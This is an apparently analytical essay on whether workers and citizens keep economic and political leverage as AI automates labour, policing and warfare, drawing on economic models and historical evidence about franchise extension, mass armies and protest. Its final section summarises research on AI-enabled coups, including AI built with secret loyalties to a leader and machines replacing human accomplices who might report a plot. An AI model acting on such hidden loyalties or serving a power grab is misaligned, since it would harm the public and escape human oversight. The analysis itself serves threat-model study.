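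Workers therefore have more to fear from mediocre machines than from brilliant ones. A machine slightly cheaper than a person takes the job but barely lowers the price of the product, while one that is a thousand times cheaper lowers the price so much that customers have money left to spend on things people still make. This argument is persuasive as long as the bottlenecks last, but the essay concedes that under full automation workers would receive a vanishing share of income.

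Others doubt that every bottleneck will disappear. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's equations and finds that people keep a role if at least one essential task is impossible to automate, or if computing power stops growing while the cost of automating such a task is still too high. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that machines struggle with things people find effortless, such as seeing and walking. His observation is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind software, but the paper assumes that an impossible task exists without identifying one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI does more, somebody has to specify what is wanted, verify the results and answer for mistakes, or worthless work will pile up unnoticed. But if machines can do every job, they can check work too. Owners might still insist that a person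 sign off on the results, but that would hardly provide jobs for billions of people.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides the best evidence on how fast the bottlenecks are shrinking. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as animation and architecture, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

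That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The index covers only work that a freelancer can send as a file, which excludes nursing, plumbing and most of the work done on corn after harvest. A client whose agent fails three times in five also still needs someone who can tell a good result from a bad one. The bottleneck argument therefore describes 2026 well enough, but if machines keep getting better at long, messy projects at this pace, it may not describe remote work for much longer.

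### Paying for a person

There is one sort of work that machines cannot take over by getting better at it. People pay to watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, although software beats him easily. Trammell examines such demand in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), where he first makes the best case he can for it. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person has and L the amount of human-made ones, and let the person's satisfaction be

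u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, so this person hardly cares who made what. But the supply of machines (K) keeps growing, while the supply of human labour (L) does not. With L held at 1, human-made goods take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because by then another machine-made good adds almost nothing. Trammell thinks standard growth models miss this because they lump all goods together as "output".

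Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, believes something like this will happen. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a joint interview with him and Trammell, the first candidate for lasting scarcity is what Imas calls the relational sector, meaning work whose value depends on a human doing it. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. He notes that Starbucks automated its shops, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. He also cites a study which found that changes in what people buy as they grow richer explain over three-quarters of the historical movement of work between farms, factories and services.

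In experimental work with Kristof Madarasz, he also found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. He and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. A print made by a human artist gained 44% in value if it was the only copy, but one made with AI gained only 21%, apparently because buyers felt that a machine could always produce another.

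These results show that people value things others cannot have, and that things seem rarer when a human makes them. They are weaker evidence about wages, because the AI prints kept nearly half of the premium, and a beach or an old master can satisfy the same desire without employing anybody. The bidders were also choosing with today's incomes and alternatives. Imas claims only that labour's share of income will stay substantial, and accepts that it may well fall.

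Trammell reaches the opposite conclusion. His simple example has only one scarce good, but land, historic objects and patented products are scarce too. Mining already accounts for 1.2% of American national income, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%. Some spending has no natural limit, because buyers want to outdo rivals with weapons or lawyers, or to live longer.

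Inventors also keep adding new goods that compete for people's spending. People bought cars and smartphones with income that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted they would spend on songs, once they had all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though no other company can sell it. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, which Imas counts as evidence for his view. But Hubmer also found that labour's share of income fell, because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

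Trammell's strongest objection is that enjoying human work takes time. A concert takes up the listener's evening, and as machine-made entertainment improves, the listener gives up more by spending the evening there. People might decline the human version even if it were free, as they now decline to travel by horse. The objection is especially strong if few people have money. To support the world's eight billion people by buying human work, each of dr_s's 10,000 owners would have to provide for 800,000 of them. An owner who spent every waking hour with them would have less than half a minute a year for each. A hand-built palace takes less of its owner's attention than a string quartet does, but it uses land and stone.

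Society could also reserve certain jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, wages keep growing even after machines can do everything, as long as enough of these jobs exist. But they also suggest that the custom might erode, because defendants may come to prefer a machine that is demonstrably fairer than a human judge, and people may be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

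Demand for human-made goods will probably keep some people's work valuable indefinitely. It is unlikely to keep the average person's work valuable unless income is already widely shared, which depends on who owns the machines.

### Do owners need customers?

Many people suspect that mass unemployment would ruin the machines' owners too, because few people would have wages to buy what the machines produced. dr_s replied that a customer with nothing to offer in return is no use to a seller. Imas illustrates the worry with a parable in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* On an island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners, each of whom wants ten of each a day. Machines take over both jobs, so the workers have nothing to spend. The owners still want only 200 items in all, so machines that could supply 10,000 stand idle.

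In his numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, while cheaper goods raise people's basic spending only from 38 to 40, in units where output starts at 100. Total spending and output both fall by nearly 48%.

The weak point of this version is its assumption that the money owners do not spend vanishes. Savings would normally finance new machines, unless interest rates could not fall far enough to make investment worthwhile. Imas also considers investment, and finds that it would have to exceed half of output to prevent a slump, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable things to invest in. But in Korinek and Suh's model, owners save 56% of output in the long run and the economy grows by 18% a year, because they can profitably invest in robots that build more robots. Owners who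 have enough of one good may also want others, such as rockets or longer lives. Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth but would probably not reverse it. He adds that we can infer little from growth about how people without wages would fare.

A cleverer version of this argument gives owners a selfish reason to share. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which people buy necessities first and luxuries only when they can afford them, and each mass-produced good belongs to one oligarch. When AI replaces the skilled workers who formed the middle class, makers of luxuries lose their market. They may therefore support a universal basic income just large enough for people to afford their product, or prefer to block AI if the state cannot raise that much tax. Makers of necessities sell to everyone either way,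 and when oligarchs compete by lobbying over the tax, the makers of necessities get it set at zero.

That outcome follows from his equations, in which redistribution always costs the oligarchs as a group more than it earns them. Suppose modern methods halve the labour each good requires. A 50% tax on profits, paid out to everyone, then lets people buy a third more goods but leaves the owners with a third less profit after tax, although some sellers gain at the expense of the others.

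Even this limited case for sharing depends on people still being able to earn wages. In Saint-Paul's model, AI replaces only skilled workers, so everyone still has some unskilled labour to sell, and the basic income adds to their wages. If that labour were worth nothing, people in the model could buy nothing at any tax rate below 100%, because the state can tax only the profits from selling to them, and without their wages there would be no sales to begin with.

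## Did the fear of revolt win ordinary people the vote and the welfare state?

Owners have also shared because they were afraid of losing everything. In 1831 at most 3% of people in England could vote, and they elected a parliament of landowners, lawyers and businessmen. Over the next hundred years, such parliaments gave the vote to almost every adult in Britain and much of western Europe, although many members knew what it might cost them. Lord Elcho, who opposed the British reform of 1867, said that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

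In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote to avert revolution, even though the new voters might tax them, and that a smaller concession would not have prevented it.

### A promise made in a dangerous year

In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority cannot vote. The poor can overthrow the rich and seize their property, though the fighting destroys part of it. They only occasionally get the chance, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war. In such a year the rich can offer them money. But the rich set taxes again the next year, when the danger may have passed, and nothing obliges them to keep paying. The poor can foresee this commitment problem.

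Suppose a revolt is possible in one year out of ten and would bring the poor 10 a year from then on. Suppose too that everyone is patient and judges each outcome by what it brings in an average year.

| Outcome | What the poor receive | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | 10 every year | 10 |
| The rich promise money but keep power | 30 in each dangerous year, nothing otherwise | 3 |
| The rich extend the vote | 20 every year | 20 |

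The promise of 30 averages only 3 a year, so the poor revolt. They would do no better by taking the 30 and revolting at the next chance, because that chance is ten years away on average and they would give up 100 by waiting. The vote succeeds because it changes who sets the taxes. Poor voters are the majority, so they can take 20 every year, whether or not anyone fears them. That is more than they would get from a revolt, and the rich would rather pay it than lose everything.

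A more frequent threat of revolt can make the rich less likely to extend the vote. If revolt were possible every other year, the same promise would average 15, and the rich could buy peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in imperial Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced health insurance and pensions in the 1880s to win workers over to the state, and a narrow elite kept governing until 1918. Germany fits this argument imperfectly, because German men could already vote for a national parliament, though it could not appoint ministers.

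If revolt were worth only 2 a year to the poor, the rich could prevent it by giving them 20 in each dangerous year, without extending the vote. If revolt were worth nothing, the rich would give nothing, because in this model they share only out of fear. So if robot armies gradually made revolt hopeless, as Noah Smith fears, people without the vote would first lose their chance of winning it and later lose any remaining handouts.

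In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor can punish a broken promise at their next opportunity to revolt. The rich may then pay the poor even in years when revolt isn't a threat, because they fear later punishment. This makes their promises more believable, but not when opportunities to revolt are too rare.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, notes that it concerns their first proposition, which says when the elite will extend the vote. The example shows a weak point in the original argument. If the poor were sure of getting the vote at the next dangerous moment, patient people would take the 30 and wait, since 20 a year starting later is better than 10 a year starting now. The rich could therefore stall, and they would have the same reason to stall the next time.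 But if they always stalled, the poor would stop waiting and revolt. Being predictable would hurt either side, so the rich would sometimes stall and the poor would sometimes revolt. The threat of revolt can still win the vote, but less reliably than the original paper implies.

The rich in this model also cannot take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows them to attempt a coup. Suppose democracy costs the rich 20 a year and a coup would cost them 100 in lost output. They gain from a coup if it keeps them in power for more than five years. The poor might offer to tax less, but this time it is their promise that isn't credible, because they could raise taxes again once the danger of a coup had passed. Coups are most tempting in a slump, when there is less output to lose, and in very unequal countries, where voters want higher taxes. In Argentina,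 universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, and coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that redistributing land or schooling could make democracy safer, because people who own more will demand less in taxes later. But the rich may stage a coup to stop the redistribution, as they did in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed land around 1950, when their governments feared communism. Neither became a democracy until decades later.

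### News from Paris

Acemoglu and Robinson support their argument with the history of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Riots often preceded British reforms, and they quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But Martin Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey. Politicians who want a reform also have reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it. And protest often failed. The Chartists, for example, campaigned for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s without getting it.

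Fear of revolt is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a measure of the threat. Counting riots at home would not show whether fear led to reform, because a bad harvest or a new idea might cause both riots and reform. News of a revolution in Paris, however, could encourage radicals in Copenhagen and alarm the Danish king even if little had changed in Denmark. The study followed twelve western European countries from 1820 to 1938 and used 16 major revolutionary events. One version of the measure gave more weight to events in nearby capitals.

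Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%. For example, if a country normally had a 4% chance of reform, a revolution abroad would have raised it to about 7%. The effect was larger in countries close to the revolution.

The weakness of this design is that revolutions came in waves, especially in 1830, 1848 and 1917–19, so anything else that spread across Europe in those years could look like the effect of fear. News from Paris, for example, spread liberal ideas as well as fear of revolt. When Aidt and Jensen accounted for those ideas by counting liberal writers in each country and in exile, the result barely changed. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimate shrank a little and became less certain. Their evidence makes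 it likely that fear mattered, but it cannot fully separate fear from the spread of ideas.

They also found that elites in countries with more unequal incomes were less willing to extend the vote in response to a threat. They argue that this is because the rich in such countries have more to lose from democracy and so prefer repression. If AI concentrated wealth, the same threat might win people less than it did in the past, even before machines made revolt impossible.

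### Riots in the countryside

Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the argument within one country. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, burning hayricks and smashing the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The riots spread across southern England between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The Whigs, an aristocratic party that favoured limited reform, came to power during this period, and their reform bill passed its first major vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called the spring 1831 election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill.

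*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) uses a record of 2,818 riots to count those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Reformers gained more seats where there had been more riots. Labourers may have rioted in places that were already turning towards reform, so Aidt and Franck also used the travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, to predict how many riots each place would have. The riots had spread along the roads, and travel time from Sevenoaks should have had little to do with local politics. Depending on the method, the riots account for between half and all of the reformers' gains. The number of riots did not predict how a constituency had voted in 1830, before most of the riots happened, which makes it less likely that existing local support for reform explains the whole result.

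The rioters got nothing from the Reform Act of 1832. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6% by adding better-off householders and tenants, but farm labourers still could not vote. The Whigs had put the riots down by force. Fear of revolt seems to have led Parliament to share power only with the next group down the social scale, who might otherwise have led a revolution.

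Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied how members of parliament voted on the bill in March 1831. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important influences on the vote, and some members stood to gain because their counties would get more seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside had none. The two studies are consistent if rural riots frightened the voters who lived near them, who then elected new members. But they also suggest that persuasion and self-interest partly explain the reform, which the model attributes to fear.

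*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* presents similar evidence from sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, where Aidt, Leon and colleagues used droughts to isolate the effect of riots. They estimate that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought can also weaken a government in other ways, for instance by cutting its revenue, so riots may not account for the whole effect. Aidt and colleagues add that such shocks bring about reform only in countries already close to it.

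### The eight-hour day

Rasmussen and Knutsen argue in *Reforming to Survive* (2022) that the Bolshevik revolution of 1917 frightened elites elsewhere into expanding the welfare state. One of their measures of the threat in each country was its representation at the 1919 meeting of the Comintern, the organisation that Lenin's government founded to spread revolution. They found that governments facing a greater threat expanded social policy further, and that some of the differences lasted for decades.

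They also searched Norwegian archives. In 1919 alone, according to Broadstreet's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Norway adopted an eight-hour working day and new social assistance, and plans followed for giving workers a part in management. Business owners and politicians who had fought such reforms now proposed them. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister, Otto Halvorsen, said people expected "the hardest of civil wars" and set out who should take over if a coup removed the government. The burst of reform ended around 1923, as the danger faded.

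Norway is a useful case because men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913, yet elections alone had not produced the eight-hour day. The threat of revolution apparently helped bring it about. The comparison between countries is less convincing, because a labour movement strong enough to matter to the Comintern could probably also win reforms through unions and elections, without anyone fearing a revolution.

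Given the commitment problem, we would expect elites to take these concessions back once they felt safe. Many survived anyway, perhaps because they now had officials to run them and beneficiaries who would vote to keep them. But employers still needed those beneficiaries as workers, so the survival of the reforms is weak evidence about what would happen under full automation.

### Reasons other than fear

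Some economists and political scientists think elites extended the vote for their own benefit. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the British elite wanted a government that built sewers and supplied clean water instead of handing out favours. A politician can win a constituency of a few hundred voters by giving jobs and contracts to just over half of them. If there are tens of thousands of voters, the same money buys too little for each, and a sewer that serves everyone wins more votes. Members of the elite who don't receive favours therefore gain from a larger electorate, even if nobody is threatening revolt.

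Britain's fast-growing industrial towns badly needed clean water, and local spending on such services rose greatly during the century of reform. But the new voters would have wanted sewers too, so the spending does not show why existing voters gave them the vote. Aidt and Jensen used the growth of towns as a rough indicator of the demand for public services and mostly found no link with suffrage reform. That counts somewhat against Lizzeri and Persico's explanation, though a town's size is a poor guide to what its richer residents wanted.

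*Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) presents a related model. If ten people rule and seize goods worth 100, each gets 10. If a hundred people rule, each gets only 1, but a harbour that everyone can use is worth as much to each of them as before. An elite can therefore make itself prefer building harbours to plundering by admitting more people. Outsiders know this and put more effort into production. The elite does this without being threatened and never gives up power. But it gains largely because other people work harder, so machines that did all the work would also remove this reason for admitting more people.

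Lizzeri and Persico's explanation for the wider vote depends less on the value of ordinary people's labour. The Victorian rich shared cities with the poor and could catch cholera from the same water, so both had an interest in keeping it clean. Owners who lived apart and were served by machines would share fewer such interests with everyone else.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in 2014 that people who push for democracy usually fear the state more than they fear the poor. As a country industrialises, manufacturers and professionals grow rich while landowners still control the government. The newly rich then demand a say to protect their property. Ansell and Samuels found that countries were more likely to democratise when income inequality was high and less likely when a few families owned most of the land. They take high income inequality as a sign that new groups were rising.

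This explanation fits the 1832 act well, since the act gave seats to the new industrial cities and votes to people with property. It fits 1867 less well, because Acemoglu and Robinson found little sign that the British middle classes, apart from a few radicals, wanted workers to vote. A rising group that wants to protect its own property has no obvious need to include people who own nothing. The owners of AI companies might well fight older elites for power without offering anything to the average person.

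Party competition may have mattered in 1867 as well. The Conservative leader, Benjamin Disraeli, helped defeat a Liberal reform bill and then passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that grateful workers would vote for him. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election and most of the new voters lived in towns, where the party was weak. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and each wanted to control its terms.

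Acemoglu and Robinson agree that changed attitudes were the main reason British women got the vote after the First World War. Suffragettes had bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they do not regard the suffragettes as a serious revolutionary threat. Votes for women also did little to shift income from rich to poor, so the rich resisted the change less. The case shows that people in power may extend rights without facing revolt, at least when they expect to lose little by it.

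Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined democratisations since 1800 and concluded that rulers may have chosen democracy deliberately, for any of the reasons theorists propose, in up to a third of them. In the rest, rulers made mistakes while trying to stay in power. Some called an election they expected to win, some started a war and lost it, and others began a small reform they could not control. Greece's military rulers, for example, backed a coup in Cyprus in 1974. Turkey invaded the island, and the Greek regime collapsed within days.

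Treisman's count seriously weakens the claim that elites calmly bought off revolution, but it does less to weaken the broader claim that ordinary people had leverage because they could cause disruption. One common mistake was to ignore protests until they brought the government down, which could happen only where protesters had the power to do it. A ruler with obedient machines could ignore protests and stay in power.

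### A week without coal

A strike lets people cause disruption without violence. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Some 200,000 people stopped work, many of them coal miners. The strikers were mostly peaceful, though civic guards shot several of them dead at Mons. Within a week parliament had given the vote to every man over 25. The electorate grew from roughly 137,000 to nearly 1.4 million, although men with property or education received up to two extra votes. Parliament reversed its decision so quickly that it probably would not have acted then without the strike.

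Belgian workers struck again in 1902 to abolish the extra votes, but the government refused, and the extra votes lasted until 1919. In Sweden, a strike for the vote helped bring about the reform of 1909. Acemoglu and Robinson report that Swedish Conservatives gave in to full democracy in 1918, when workers' protests looked like the start of a revolution. Such cases may not be typical. A 2007 study by the political scientist Wonik Kim linked strikes to suffrage reform in twelve western European countries, but Aidt and Jensen found that the link does not hold after accounting for lasting differences between countries or for events common to all of them.

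The Belgian strike damaged the economy because the country ran on coal and only miners could dig it. It also showed the government how many people were willing to act together. If machines dug the coal, a strike would no longer do that damage, but people could still show their numbers by marching. Marches would influence few governments other than those that needed the marchers' votes or feared what the crowd might do next.

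### The size of the concession

The evidence that fear of revolt helped win ordinary people the vote is fairly strong. Riots and foreign revolutions affected when reforms came, and in 1832 they may have decided whether a reform passed. But fear was rarely the only cause, and it explains much less of the money that ordinary people later received.

Fear of revolt in western Europe was probably greatest in the years after 1917. Yet the economic historian Peter Lindert calculated that in 1930 Germany, the largest spender among the countries he studied, devoted under 5% of its national income to pensions, health, housing and support for the poor and unemployed. Rich countries now spend around a fifth on average. Most of the increase came after 1945, when revolution was unlikely in countries such as Britain and Sweden, though competition with the Soviet Union may have sustained some of the fear.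 Voters chose most of these programmes in ordinary elections, so fear did more to win people the vote than to create the welfare state directly.

Transfers also cannot explain much of the first large fall in British inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson cite figures in which Britain's Gini coefficient fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, and attribute the fall to the wider franchise. Some historians dispute the figures. If the fall did happen, state pensions and national insurance could not have caused it, because Britain introduced both after 1901. The vote may have helped indirectly, through free schools and laws that strengthened unions, but the gains still had to reach most families as wages, which employers paid because they needed the work.

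If ordinary people lost their power to disrupt, citizens of a democracy could still vote for a share of what machines produced, unless those in control took the vote away. People under a dictatorship would first have to win the vote from a ruler who no longer needed to fear them.

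## Would machines that police and fight remove that check?

No ruler can fight a war or put down a revolt alone. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his soldiers like men, by winning them over. Ordinary people have gained from this because governments that needed millions of soldiers had reason to offer them something, and because soldiers facing a crowd could refuse to fire on it.

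### Armies that came by train

Armies of millions are fairly new. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, recorded the forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which those powers were at war:

| Century | Size of army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
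| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Food used to limit the size of armies. Somebody had to carry an army's supplies, so soldiers mostly lived off the land they marched through, and an army of millions would have starved. Trains could bring enough food for an army that large. France first made serious military use of railways in 1859, and after that date armies at war were on average two million men larger. The mobilisation rate rose by about two percentage points, then fell by a similar amount after 1970, when missiles began to deliver explosives accurately from far away.

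Countries with more railway track also mobilised more people. Governments that expected war did not generally build more track, so the railways probably made the larger armies possible. The evidence for the later decline in mobilisation is thinner, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

These figures fit poorly with Noah Smith's history, in which guns gave common people their power. By 1800 Europeans had fought with guns for centuries, yet the great powers still had less than 2% of their people in uniform. Army sizes didn't jump after the French Revolution either, despite its idea of a nation in arms. If ordinary people got their leverage from the number of soldiers they supplied, they had it for little more than a century.

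### The conscription of wealth

They did well out of that century. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) used data on top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 and found that mass mobilisation for war raised them by 15 to 17 percentage points, while giving all men the vote had no detectable effect. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) had already found much the same for inheritance tax. The First World War made the biggest difference. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their later book, quotes its figures for the average top rate, which rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised, and from 10% to 17% in those that did not.

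Everybody's taxes rose, but the rich paid far more of the increase. A Briton with £100 a year paid about 5% of it in tax in 1913 and 10% in 1918. For someone with £10,000, that share rose from 8% to 43%.

Scheve and Stasavage think people came to see taxing the rich as fair because the state was already making young men risk their lives. Campaigners demanded the "conscription of wealth". Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. In the British parliament, arguments that the rich should pay to make up for some other unfairness by the state rose from under 6% of all claims about fair taxation to 62% once the war was under way.

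Hemel suspects that bargaining power mattered more than argument. Armies needed soldiers, and the poor and the middle class could supply most of them, so they could demand more in return. Neither explanation easily accounts for the top American income tax rate after the Korean War, which stayed above 90% for more than a decade, then dropped to 70% just as the United States was sending more troops to Vietnam.

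Evidence from within Britain gives the fairness explanation some support. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) traced the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War. For each extra percentage point in the death rate among a constituency's conscripts, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote in the elections of 1918 to 1935. Members of parliament for the worst-hit constituencies were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, especially if they were Conservatives. Britain had stopped conscripting by 1920, so voters were no longer bargaining over the supply of soldiers. They seem to have wanted compensation for sacrifices already made, although Tchaouchev accepts that governments also had war loans to repay.

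Military service did not lead to higher taxes on the rich in every country. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's calculations, mass war raised the top tax rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by almost nothing in others. A second method gave a much smaller gap, which could be due to chance. Dorr and Shin (2020) found in *War, inequality, and taxation* that the rich paid more only where they lacked the resources to block the increase. Haffert (2019) found in *War mobilization or war destruction?* that taxes on the rich rose much less where the fighting had wrecked the country's physical capital, because governments wanted the rich to invest in rebuilding it.

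On either explanation, an army of machines would end this source of leverage, since it needs no recruits and leaves no bereaved families with a claim on the rich. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve expects future wars to depend on drones and professional soldiers, and top tax rates to stay well below their post-war levels. But most rich democracies have kept their welfare states despite having had no mass armies for decades. Ordinary people evidently did not need to fight in mass armies to keep a share, at least while employers still needed their labour.

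### Soldiers who would not shoot

Soldiers can also protect ordinary people by doing nothing. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had assembled thousands of armed police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some militiamen stayed at home, and others made it clear they did not want to fight their neighbours. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The leadership in Berlin gave no order in time, the police let the march go by, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

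Tunisia's police shot and killed many protesters in the weeks before President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. The army, which Ben Ali had sent into the streets, mostly held its fire. According to a popular story, its chief, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot, but it is doubtful that he received one. Ben Ali could see that he was losing control of his forces. On the day Ben Ali fled, the head of an anti-terrorist police unit detained several of the president's relatives at Tunis airport without orders.

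The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute part of the difference to defections by security forces. An unarmed crowd gives soldiers little reason to fear for their lives, and a large one probably includes people they know. Campaigns did much better where security forces defected. But some forces must have defected because the government was already losing, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of defections.

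Governments can already work around soldiers who might refuse to act against protesters. In Beijing in May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the students in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and found other units, which opened fire in June. When Bahrain's Sunni monarchy faced a mostly Shia uprising in 2011, it had already recruited some of its security forces from Sunnis abroad. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to help, and the monarchy survived. A robot army would take Bahrain's method further, because robots would have no family or community ties to the protesters.

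### Fewer police and more cameras

A government that stops people from gathering never has to find out whether its soldiers would fire on a crowd. Preventing gatherings used to take many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million, and it still failed to keep crowds off the streets of Leipzig.

Facial recognition does some police work in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with local police purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, police bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras, mostly in the following quarter. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on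 patrol.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Police bought it where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would have been misleading. Protests are more likely in some weather conditions than in others, so the researchers checked whether weather that usually brought people out had less effect where the police already owned more AI. In places with substantially more of it than average (one standard deviation), the effect was about a quarter smaller, and where police had also bought more cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments.

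The simplest version of the estimate is only narrowly distinguishable from chance. Purchases of police AI, unlike the weather, were not random, so the places that bought it may have differed in other ways that also discouraged protest. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Still, this is direct evidence that software can do some of the work of repression and reduce the number of officers on the street, years before anything close to full automation.

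Protesters elsewhere have also been succeeding less often. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Chenoweth points to smaller crowds, a reliance on street marches rather than strikes, and organising online, where governments can watch.

### Robots at the front

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in using robots in combat. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry, and that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. Most of these robots carry supplies or bring back the wounded, but some fight. A Ukrainian unit reported that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days.

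People controlled that robot from a distance, and others had to service and reload it every couple of days. Flying drones have become somewhat more independent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link. A pilot usually still picks the target. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

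These machines have not yet replaced the mass army. Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 people under arms. That is roughly 3% of the population under its control, close to the twentieth-century average for great powers at war. People still build, repair and launch the drones, and infantry still hold most of the ground. Governing a town is even harder, because it means searching houses, questioning witnesses and telling protesters from shoppers, and nothing at the front suggests that robots could do this without people. A ruler who only wanted to frighten a crowd into going home would need robots to do much less.

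For now, robots shift the power to refuse orders towards pilots, technicians and programmers. Each is harder to replace than a rifleman, which adds to their leverage. But a few thousand specialists are easier for a government to pay well and select for loyalty than a million conscripts. Full automation would eliminate the specialists' jobs too, leaving only the people who give the machines their orders.

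### A coup with few accomplices

Even people who command soldiers find it hard to seize power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and half failed. Plotters have to recruit others, any of whom may inform on them, and then persuade the rest of the army not to resist.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worry most about AI that a government or company makes loyal to its leader, secret loyalties built into systems that other people rely on, and a small group having sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The danger could come from generals, an elected leader who refuses to leave, or the head of an AI company.

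Replacing people with machines leaves fewer people who might report a plot. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If ten people and a set of obedient machines could do the same job, it would be about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another and choose their accomplices carefully.

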